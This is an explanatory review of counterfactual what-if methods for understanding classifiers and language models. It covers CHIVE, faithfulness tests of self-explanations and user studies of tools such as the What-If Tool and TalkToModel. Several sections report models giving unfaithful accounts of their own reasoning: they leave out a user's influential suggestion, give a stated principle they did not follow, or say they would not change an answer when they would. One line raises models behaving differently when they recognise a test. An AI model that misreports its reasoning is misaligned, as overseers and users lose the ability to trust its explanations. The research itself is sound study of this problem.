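Rewriting keeps the grammar intact but can change the tone. Suppose a longer review includes "Our waiter rolled his eyes when my mother asked for water", and the explainee replaces this with "Our waiter was friendly". The edit makes the service good, but it also turns an angry anecdote into a flat remark. If the rating rises, either change could be the cause. As a control edit, she can write "Our waiter was impolite", which is just as flat but leaves the service bad.

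Deleting the remark and reversing it also answer different questions, just as erasing the stroke of a 7 and making it wavy do.

### Edits written by people

Abraham and colleagues paid crowd workers to make both kinds of edit. The workers rewrote real reviews from the booking website OpenTable as the diner would have written them if one aspect of the meal had been different and everything else the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each edit aimed to make one of them good, bad or unmentioned. The project produced a collection of 15,089 texts from 2,299 original reviews. Five other workers judged each aspect of every text, and five rated the text from one to five stars.

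The researchers measured how much these edits changed the output of BERT, an early language model they had trained further to predict ratings. They also calculated how much the same kinds of edit changed people's ratings.

| Change to the service | Average change in the classifier's rating | Average change in people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Bad to good | +1.42 | +0.98 |
| Bad to unmentioned | +0.89 | +0.91 |
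| Good to unmentioned | −0.45 | −0.53 |

Service clearly affects the classifier's output, but food affects it more. Changing the food from bad to good raised the classifier's rating by 1.90 stars. Abraham and colleagues consider the effects on the classifier's ratings well aligned with those on people's ratings. The largest gap in the table is for changing service from bad to good, which raised the classifier's rating by almost half a star more than it raised people's.

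For 99 per cent of the edits, a majority of the judges agreed that the worker had given the aspect its intended value. But the judges did not assess tone or length, and many edits were extensive. On a scale from 0 (identical texts) to 1 (completely different texts), the edits clustered around 0.28 and 0.77. An edit of 0.77 replaces most of the review, so some of the measured effect may come from other changes in the wording.

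The collection can also be used to check methods that estimate a feature's effect without making the edit. Abraham and colleagues compared several of these, including TCAV and a variant of SHAP, with a simple matching method. To estimate what the classifier would output if the service in a review were good, the matching method finds another real review that has good service and otherwise the same aspects, and uses the classifier's output for that review. Most of the more elaborate methods did no better than matching.

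### Edits written by language models

Rewriting thousands of texts by hand is slow, so researchers now often have language models do it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that also chooses which edits to try. An investigator model searches another model's responses to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt that produced it in 5 to 15 ways. Because responses vary randomly, CHIVE collects 30 for each version of the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs.

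In one case, the language model Gemma 3 had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, the result can be anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The investigator suspected the names "max" and "min" caused the error.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
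|---|---|
| None | 87 per cent |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3 per cent |
| Rename only "max" | about 17 per cent |
| Rename only "min" | about 7 per cent |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57 per cent |
| Add a comment explaining what each one does | 73 per cent |
| Remove the rest of the program | 93 per cent |

These edits confirm the suspicion and also show that the two names interact, like the two strokes of the plain 7, since either name alone causes few errors. "Upper" and "lower" also cause many errors, which suggests that the meaning of the names matters, not their exact spelling. Removing the rest of the program tests a rival hypothesis, that the surrounding code caused the errors, and the result counts against it.

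Not all model-written edits are this clean. When Karvonen and colleagues selected results for a benchmark, a language model acting as judge flagged about 10 per cent of the edits for changing more than one thing. They also had another program repeat the experiments, and about 10 per cent of the results did not hold up. An investigation cost about $1.90, so repeating a doubtful one is cheap.

A language model can also edit a text to flip its own classification of it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models classify film reviews as positive or negative, and pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other. Each model then made the smallest edit that it predicted would change its answer, and classified the edited text again. The edited text is a counterfactual explanation only if the class changes;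 otherwise, the model's prediction was wrong. The share of successful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

In one version of the experiment, the models first had to identify the passage behind their answer and then edit it. These edits were smaller and more often matched passages that people had marked as important, but they changed the predicted class less often. An edit can therefore look sensible to a reader and still miss what the classifier responds to. Users of *InterroLang* (2023), a dialogue tool for text classifiers, however, rated its machine-written counterfactual edits below everything else it offered.

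### Checking an explanation with an inserted word

Language models can classify a text and explain the result in the same response. A model might rate a review at three stars and add "because the waiter was rude". That explanation is plausible, but the model may have produced it because people commonly give such reasons. In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues proposed a four-step check of such explanations, called the counterfactual test.

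1. The model classifies a text.
2. A program inserts a random word, either an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb. "Rude waiter" might become "rude temporary waiter".
3. The model classifies the edited text and explains its answer.
4. If the class has changed, the program checks whether the explanation contains the inserted word.

If "temporary" raised the rating to four stars but the explanation mentions only the lobster, the explanation has left out a word that affected the rating. A model's score is the share of such changes for which its explanation mentions the word.

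A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole text in every explanation, but the reader would not learn which words mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, therefore also count the words that made no difference, and check whether explanations mention influential words more often than the others.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation does not |
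|---|---|---|
| The class changes | 60 | 40 |
| The class stays the same | 180 | 720 |

The original test gives 60/100, or 0.60. The corrected version uses the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

(60 × 720 − 40 × 180) / √(100 × 900 × 240 × 760) ≈ 0.28.

A model that mentions 95 per cent of all inserted words, whether or not they matter, scores 0.95 on the original test but has a phi coefficient of 0.

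An earlier form of the correction weighs each word by how much it changes the scores of all the classes, even if the predicted class stays the same. The effect is half the sum of the absolute changes. If the scores for three classes go from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, the effect is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0)/2 = 0.30. This version uses more information, but it requires the scores, which companies do not always release. The two corrections largely agree. Across the settings that Siegel and colleagues examined, the phi coefficient accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the weighted version, whereas the original test accounted for 6 per cent.

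They applied the tests to 62 models from eight families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, using 20,000 insertions for each of three collections of questions. Larger models did better. Half of the models had received extra training to follow instructions. This training often changed the length of their explanations, but there was little sign that it made them more accurate. Longer explanations include more of the words that matter, but also more that don't.

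One weakness of the test is that inserting random adjectives usually produces odd sentences, so Siegel and colleagues had another language model rate the results for naturalness. They still found many unnatural sentences among the top 20 per cent, so they kept only the top 5 per cent. Inserting one word at a time also misses reasons that can substitute for each other, as erasing one stroke of the crossed seven does. Finally, the program searches only for the word itself, so an explanation that calls "temporary" irrelevant counts as mentioning it, while one that uses a synonym does not.

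More fundamentally, a model could get a good result merely by imitating human explanations, because these will name the right words if people and models rely on the same words to solve a problem. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility because models that imitated human explanations did about as well as those that composed their own. Distinguishing imitation from accurate self-report would take tasks that people and models solve differently.

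### Asking the model what it would have answered

The user of a language model classifier could skip editing the review and ask the model, "Would you have given a different rating if the review hadn't mentioned the waiter?" The reply is a prediction of what a rerun would show, because the model has processed only the original review and the question, not the review without the waiter. To check the prediction, someone has to delete the remark and rerun the model in a fresh conversation.

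One rerun may not show whether the edit changed the rating, since the rating might have changed without it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, allowed for this when they tested eleven frontier models in October 2026. The models answered factual questions to which a user had added a suggested answer, and then had to name any supplied information they had relied on. The researchers then removed the suggestion and asked each question four more times. When a model had originally given the suggested answer, the suggestion counted as influential if the model gave that answer at most once without it, and as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times.

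Nine of the eleven models acknowledged only 1 to 31 per cent of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71 per cent, but it also credited 65 per cent of the suggestions that made no difference. The researchers score each model by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions it acknowledges and the share of the others it correctly leaves out. GPT-5.5 scored highest. It acknowledged 55 per cent of the influential suggestions and wrongly credited 23 per cent of the rest, for a balanced accuracy of (0.55 + 0.77)/2 = 0.66, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

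Spelling out the exact criterion for "relied on" did not help the open models on which Zhou and colleagues tried it, although the phrase is arguably vague and a model might reasonably say it relied on a suggestion it merely agreed with. Training did help. They took four open models' own responses, corrected only the final statement to match the reruns, and trained the models on the corrected responses, which raised balanced accuracy to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training a model to acknowledge the suggestion in its written reasoning was much less useful, because the acknowledgement did not carry over to the final answer, which is what the user reads. Balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning and 0.50 in the final answer.

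Karvonen and colleagues asked models the what-if question directly. In one experiment, users described a personal conflict and added their own opinion about who was in the wrong. The models gave a verdict that agreed with the user, and then had to predict whether removing the opinion would change that verdict. Removing it changed the verdict in half the cases.

| Model | Predicted a change when there was one | Predicted a change when there was none |
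|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11 per cent | 0 |

Before training, the small model always predicted a change and the large one never did, so both were right exactly half the time. The large model's confident denial in any single case therefore gave no information about whether a change would occur. Training on the results of CHIVE's experiments helped the small model a great deal on this task, but the large one only slightly.

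Models also underestimate how much missing information would change their answers. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models that process both text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave each model only part of an input, such as a film's plot summary without its poster. The model named the film's genres, predicted what it would answer if it also had the poster, and then answered again with the poster. The study covered four tasks, and in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing part, answers changed more often than the model had predicted. The median predicted rate of change was at most 9.6 per cent on any task, while the median actual rate for the films was 70.1 per cent.

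The figure for films is high partly because adding or dropping a single genre counts as a change. The two answers also came from differently worded prompts, and the wording may have caused some of the changes. The prompt also included a hint that repeating an answer was normal if the missing part would add nothing. When the researchers removed this hint for two of the models, the median predicted rate for films rose from 10.3 to 32.0 per cent. But across the alternative wordings they tried, the actual rate was still higher than the predicted rate in 52 of 64 cases, so the wording does not explain the whole gap.

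Results are better when the question is whether a model's explanation helps someone else predict its answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make predictions from short descriptions, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

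(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the result is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that explanations also help human readers, but how much they help depends on how the researchers construct the edited questions.

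For this reason, Mayne and colleagues avoided random words and free rewriting. They took the similar patients from real medical records and allowed at most two features to differ. This keeps the inputs realistic, but when two features differ, a changed answer does not show which one caused the change.

Despite the average gain, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue towards four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men. Under its stated principle, it would have made the same choice in both cases, so the swap showed that the explanation had left out something that influenced the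 choice.

These findings are compatible with the poor results for user suggestions. A model may describe ordinary criteria such as chest pain fairly well and still fail to report that a user's opinion changed its answer. Mayne and colleagues also count any information that improves a prediction, whereas Zhou and colleagues require a correct judgment about one particular influence.

Researchers disagree about whether a model can predict itself better than an outsider can. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests a small advantage. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on records of their own and each other's behaviour, and found that each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. They note that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own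 Computations* did find an advantage with the same two models. In that paper, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of whether and how an answer would change if certain words were removed.

Training a model to predict itself also changes the model, so correct answers taken from reruns of the old version may be wrong for the new one. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model on such answers while penalising changes in its other behaviour. In cases where the old and new versions behaved differently, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 79, 82 and 63 per cent of the time in three sets of tasks, although it had learned only from the old version's answers. Without the penalty, its predictions fitted the old version better. A model's predictions about itself can therefore track moderate changes in its behaviour, but checking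 whether they do requires rerunning the new version.

Anyone who can rerun a model has little need for its predictions about itself. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such predictions would be most valuable where nobody can make a clean edit, such as when asking whether a model answered differently because it had recognised a test. However, nobody can check the predictions in those cases by rerunning the model.

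## How people ask what-if questions and what they learn

People who cannot program need a tool to edit an input and rerun a classifier. Some tools let them edit a picture, others let them overwrite a value in a table, and a few accept a question typed in plain English.

### Editing a picture, changing a row, typing a question

In Weld's imagined dialogue, a user suspects that a classifier recognised a fish by its background. He first asks for an explanation, which comes from LIME, a program that runs the classifier on many altered copies of the picture and fits a simple model to the results. He then asks which training pictures influenced the classifier most. These pictures contain anemones, so the background may well matter, but they also suggest that the classifier is recognising a clownfish. He removes the background only after seeing both the explanation and the training pictures.

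If the label stays "fish" after the background is removed, the background was not necessary. Removing the fish instead would test whether the background was sufficient. Weld writes the exchange as a conversation only for illustration and expects a graphical tool to work better. Kirchler and colleagues' interface for editing faces is one such tool.

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a free program from Google that shows each row of a data table as a dot. The user clicks on a dot to see the row's values, changes one and reruns the classifier. The program then displays the new score and how far it rose or fell.

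*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that accepts typed questions. A language model translates each question into a short command, and the system runs the command and inserts the result into a prewritten sentence.

One question Slack and colleagues used to test their system was how applicant 89's chance of being a bad credit risk would change if the loan were larger by 250. Suppose she has asked for 2,000 and her score for "bad risk" is 0.46. In the What-If Tool, the user would find her row, replace 2,000 with 2,250 and rerun the classifier. If the new score is 0.48, the tool shows that score and the rise of 0.02.

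In TalkToModel, the user types the question, and the translation should look roughly like this:

likelihood(change(filter(data, id, 89), loan amount, 250, increase)).

The innermost command selects applicant 89, the next one adds 250 to her loan, and the outermost one gets the score from the classifier. Both tools rerun the same classifier on the same edited row, so both should report 0.48.

Typing a question is easier than searching for a row, but the language model can mistranslate it. If it writes "set" instead of "increase", the system will report the correct score for a loan of 250, when the user had asked about increasing the loan by 250. Slack and colleagues checked translations of about 200 questions on credit, which crowd workers had reworded. The best language model they tried produced exactly the right command for 63.5 per cent of them. Its accuracy was 74.6 per cent when its training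 had included the same combination of commands, and 44.6 per cent when it had not. The system's replies state which edit it made, for example that it increased body mass index by 10, so an attentive user can notice a mistake.

Few loan applicants could use either tool on the classifier used to assess them, because both tools require access to the classifier and a dataset. Wexler and colleagues hoped to reach journalists and activists as well as engineers. After trying the program with various users, they narrowed its intended audience to people with some machine learning experience.

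### Getting an answer and learning from it

Slack and colleagues tested whether people could get correct answers from TalkToModel. They recruited 45 health care workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each participant used TalkToModel to answer five questions about a diabetes classifier and a dashboard to answer five similar ones. The dashboard offers much the same analyses through menus and charts.

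The health care workers answered 86 per cent of the questions with TalkToModel, and 92 per cent of those answers were correct. With the dashboard, they answered 75 per cent, and 66 per cent of those answers were correct. They therefore got about 79 per cent of all questions right with TalkToModel and 49 per cent with the dashboard. All the answers the specialists gave with TalkToModel were correct, but only about half of the specialists said they would rather use it in future. The median time per question was 159 seconds with the dashboard and 76 seconds with TalkToModel.

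This is good evidence that typing a question is an easy way to get an answer. It does not show that the participants understood the classifier any better afterwards, because they had the tool throughout. Only one question in each set of five was a what-if question, such as how likely patient 293 would be to have diabetes if they lowered their body mass index by five. Almost half of the health care workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features, which took several steps to look up.

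Researchers measure what people learn by taking the tool away and asking them to predict the classifier's outputs. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, did this with a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They recruited 200 people online and analysed the results from 107 of them.

The participants first predicted the income class of several people without help. In the learning phase, one group received a written report on each case with answers to all the available questions. The other group saw a list of the same questions and clicked on those they wanted answered. One of the questions was what would happen if a chosen attribute changed and all the others stayed the same. At the end, both groups predicted the classifier's output for the people from the first test.

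The two groups did about equally well in the first test, but the group that chose its questions did better in the final test, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004). The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the classifier, so the people who had learned more did not seem to notice it.

The researchers then compared the 15 people in the question group who had improved most with 15 who had stayed the same or got worse. Those who improved asked more questions overall and many more what-if questions about single attributes. They typically asked for the most important attributes first and then tested some of them. The others more often began with a what-if question and stopped after a short series. Both groups rated what-if questions as the least useful kind.

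This comparison does not show that what-if questions caused the improvement, since people who try harder may both ask more questions and learn more. The choice of participants is also a problem. Mindlin and colleagues added a random attribute, "Work Life Balance", which had no effect on the prediction, and excluded anyone who used it to justify an answer in the final test. This removed careless participants, but it could also have removed careful ones who had reached a false conclusion about the classifier, and a study of understanding should count them.

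### More control with the same information

People who explore a classifier through an interactive tool usually see more of its outputs than people who read a fixed explanation, so if they understand it better, the extra information may be the reason. In a laboratory experiment in Karlsruhe, published in 2026 as *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tried to separate the effect of interacting with the tool from the effect of seeing more outputs.

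The 64 participants were students of technical subjects. They studied a classifier with five input features, called A to E so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Only A, B and C affected the output, while D and E were related to each other. For each of ten cases, participants could click a button to see ten counterfactual explanations and click again for more. Sliders set how readily the search algorithm would change each feature, and could exclude a feature altogether.

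All participants could request as many explanations as they liked. The sliders stayed in the middle for one group, the program set them at random for another, and participants in the third group moved them themselves. After 30 minutes, everyone answered questions about which features mattered, what the classifier would output for new cases, and which change would reverse an output.

| | Fixed sliders | Random sliders | Participant moves sliders |
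|---|---|---|---|
| Cases opened plus sets of explanations requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Measured understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Participants who controlled the sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed sliders, but they understood the classifier no better. They were more frustrated than either of the other groups. They excluded features from a third of the possible places, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to simplify the task.

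The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Each group had only about 21 people, and most scored well on a simple classifier, which left little room for improvement. The groups also did not get quite equal information, because participants with fixed sliders saw only the explanations that one setting produces. Comparing random sliders with user-controlled ones is fairer, and user control brought no gain in that comparison either.

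Participants used sliders to tell an algorithm which features it should prefer to change, and the algorithm then chose the new values. They were not asking what-if questions, because they could not enter a feature value themselves and see the output. The result is evidence against the idea that every kind of control helps, but it does not show whether people would learn more by making their own edits.

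It also suggests that people should not rely on what they have learned when they could rerun the classifier. The test included five questions in which participants had to predict an output or choose the change that would reverse one. The groups averaged between 3.7 and 3.9 correct answers. Guessing would have given about 2.2, so participants had learned something, but they still missed about one question in four after half an hour with a classifier that used three features.

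Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Kölmel and colleagues cite 2019 work by Cheng and colleagues in which sliders improved people's understanding of a classifier for student applications but took more time. In a study by Bove and colleagues, an interactive display for an insurance classifier made people more satisfied without improving their understanding. Participants in Mindlin's study could decide what to find out next, while Bove's could only sort and display the relevant features, which may be why Mindlin's participants learned more than the people who read the report.

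### Better understanding and better decisions

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether asking what-if questions improves the decisions people make with a classifier's help. The study used three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, and guessing a person's profession from a short biography. Each task had 1,296 participants, divided into six groups.

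Some groups saw a fixed explanation, with the important features or words in colour. Others could also edit the input. They could make a defendant older with a slider, change the type of offence, or delete a word from a biography, and see how the classifier's prediction changed. Some groups had this help only while practising, and others also had it during the test.

The groups that could make edits did not predict more accurately than those with fixed explanations in any of the three tasks. They were also no better at rejecting the classifier's wrong predictions. But in both tasks about defendants, they were more likely to find the help useful during the test. The interactive groups took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

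These results concern what defendants went on to do, which the classifier often predicted wrongly. For release before trial, it was right in 68 per cent of the cases that resembled its training data, and people without help were right in 61 per cent. Someone could learn how such a classifier responds to age and still not know whether a particular defendant will appear in court. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the edits taught people something about the classifier.

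A pilot study with 15 people suggests another reason for the result. Liu and colleagues watched the participants over video calls and found that they either ignored the editing tool or played with it for a long time. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Before the large experiment, the researchers added a video with an example and a reminder to use the tool, but the experiment still showed no gain in accuracy.

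People may benefit more from asking questions when they have a specific problem to solve. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) studied programs that play a game or drive a simulated car. The user chooses how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between, and the system finds matching clips in a library of recordings. In the game Frogger, for example, the program sometimes moved the frog backwards for no apparent reason, and a user could ask for clips in which it did so even though the road ahead was clear.

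In one study, people without expert knowledge could write and understand such requests. In another, participants with some knowledge of AI were better at finding faults in a program's behaviour with ASQ-IT than with a fixed selection of clips. They also formed hypotheses about the program and then confirmed or rejected them, which is how what-if questions are supposed to work.

But ASQ-IT finds recordings of what the program has already done, and does not change a situation and run the program again. In Pearl's terms, its users are seeing, not doing, so they cannot be sure that a car on its left makes the frog move backwards. The programs also choose a series of moves, so the result may not hold for people who ask why a classifier gave one label.

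### Asking for confirmation

Someone who suspects that large loans count against applicants may try larger and larger loans and see the score for "bad risk" rise each time. But the score would also rise if the classifier responded to the monthly payment, which grows with the loan. To find out which one matters, she would have to lengthen the loan as well, so that the payment stayed the same. Someone who only wants to confirm her suspicion has no reason to try this.

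Some evidence suggests that people's existing ideas influence what they learn from a tool. After the experiment on defendants, Liu and colleagues asked participants which three features had most influenced their own predictions. In the task about release before trial, participants who could make edits named age and type of offence more often, and earlier convictions less often, than those with fixed explanations. In the task about repeat offences, they named race and sex more often. The researchers suggest that making edits may reinforce people's existing biases.

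This is only indirect evidence of confirmation bias, because the researchers asked which features participants had relied on and did not compare the participants' edits. Race was also among the three features most closely correlated with the outcome in the data on repeat offences, so some participants may have noticed a real pattern.

In the pilot study, people also resisted answers they did not expect. The classifier treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would keep to the terms of release, and one participant thought it should do the opposite. Another dismissed the classifier's view of drug offences because they considered such offences minor. Both were sensibly judging whether the classifier was right about defendants, but someone who wants to know how a classifier works has to accept that it may respond to a feature in a way that makes no sense.

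### Stopping at the first flip

Wexler and colleagues give an example in which stopping at the first changed prediction would have been misleading. A neural network uses census data to score how likely people are to have a high income. It gave one person with a capital gain of $3,411 a score of 0.336. When the researchers raised the gain to $20,000, the score rose to 0.991 and the prediction flipped.

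The tool can also find the most similar person in the data who received the other prediction. In this case, that person was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gain. This gives a reason to doubt that larger capital gains always raise the network's score, because lacking the first person's $3,411 gain should then have counted against the second person.

The age and the working hours might have made up for it. To check, the researchers varied only the capital gain and looked at how the score changed. The network treated a small gain as a sign of low income, but not a gain of zero. About 90 per cent of the people in the data had no capital gain, so a gain of zero was little help in predicting income. The edit from $3,411 to $20,000 had given a correct answer, but a further edit to zero would have shown that the simple rule was wrong.

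A user who stops at the first flip also doesn't learn how large a change was needed. The person in the example might have received the other prediction at $8,000, or only at $19,000. With a single click, the What-If Tool plots the score over a range of values, which shows where the prediction changes.

### Generalising from a few cases

Participants in the pilot study of Liu and colleagues sometimes generalized from one example. One participant had seen defendants with a drug offence who had previously failed to appear in court. The next defendant also had a drug offence but had always appeared, so the participant predicted that the defendant would keep to the terms of release. The classifier used seven features, and the other five could have outweighed the difference in court appearances. The researchers noticed that people focused on a few patterns they had learned and disagreed with the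 classifier when a new case did not fit them.

A tool can make it easier to test a rule on many cases at once. In a conversation from Slack and colleagues' paper, a user asks what a diabetes classifier predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index were 10 points higher. The share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2 to 69.9 per cent, a change that editing a single patient could not have shown.

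The rise of 16.7 percentage points is a net figure, however. It would be the same if 16.7 per cent of predictions changed to "diabetes" and none changed the other way, or if 20 per cent changed to "diabetes" and 3.3 per cent changed the other way. At least 30.1 per cent of the patients were not predicted to have diabetes even after the edit, so the user still cannot infer what would happen to any particular patient.

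### Reading too much into an answer

In the Karlsruhe experiment, students with fixed sliders rated their understanding higher than students who controlled the sliders, but did no better in the test. Kölmel and colleagues compare this with the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand a complicated mechanism until they have to explain it. The students with fixed sliders saw less of the classifier's behaviour, so they may have had fewer chances to notice what they did not know.

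An explanation can also make a claim more convincing without adding any evidence for it. Weld cites experiments by the psychologist Derek Koehler in which people thought a statement was more likely to be true after seeing an explanation of it. If this happens with classifiers, a user who hears that applicant 89 is a bad risk because of the size of her loan may become more confident that she is a bad risk. But the explanation is only of the classifier's score, which may be wrong.

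A project by students at MIT, which Wexler and colleagues report as a success, shows how easily people can conclude more from an answer than it supports. The students wanted to know whether the Boston police searched people fairly. They trained a simple classifier on police records to predict whether officers would search or frisk someone, and examined it with the What-If Tool. They expected age, gender and race to matter, but when they looked for the most similar person with the other prediction, the two records often differed only in the date, the time and the officer's identification number. They concluded that the officer was the most important feature.

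The tool's similarity measure makes this conclusion doubtful. When two records have different values for a categorical feature, the tool sets their distance on that feature to the probability that two random records would share a value. If half the records were of men and half were of women, a difference in sex would count as 0.5. If 500 officers had each made the same number of stops, a difference in officer would count as only 0.002. A change of officer therefore barely affects similarity, so the search for the most similar record will tend to find records with a different officer.

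The students had still found something important, since they could flip many predictions by changing the officer alone. To show that the officer mattered more than race, they would have had to change each of them in the same records and compare the effects. Even then, the result would have described their classifier, and it could be evidence about the police only to the extent that the classifier reproduced how officers decide.

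### Tools that suggest the next question

A better tool might prevent many of these problems. After the user increases applicant 89's loan amount, it could offer to lengthen the loan too, to test the rival hypothesis about monthly payments. It could also suggest a control edit, try several amounts instead of one, and repeat the edit for 100 other applicants.

The What-If Tool already does part of this, and it has helped people find things they were not looking for. The MIT students had not planned to study the officers until the search for similar records drew their attention to them. In another case, a researcher at a technology company was editing single rows to see how a model responded, then looked at the curves and saw that a feature that should have had a large effect had none in any row. The researcher suspected that the model never received this feature and found a long-standing bug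 in the program that should have supplied it.

The people who built the tool wrote these reports and had a strong incentive to choose cases in which it worked. The reports show that a suggestion can lead someone to a better hypothesis, but not how often that happens or how often a suggestion leads to a worse one.

Experiments offer limited support for guiding users' what-if questions. Hoque and Mueller found that users of Outcome-Explorer made fewer changes to variables that could not affect the outcome, because they could see the causal graph. In a study by Mindlin and colleagues, the most successful participants first asked which attributes mattered and then tested them. A tool could suggest this order to everyone, but Mindlin and colleagues leave open whether it should, or whether people learn more when they follow their own questions. Kölmel and colleagues recommend that tools explain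 which hypothesis an action would test and propose informative what-if questions, but they did not test these recommendations.

A program can also propose rival hypotheses and test them itself, as CHIVE did when it investigated Gemma's error about random numbers. But that does not show that people given such suggestions will understand or act on them.

To test this directly, researchers could give two groups of people Penzel and Denzler's networks for classifying cats and dogs and the same picture-editing program, but have the program suggest rival hypotheses and control edits to only one group. They could then count how many people in each group correctly identified the networks that depended on fur colour.
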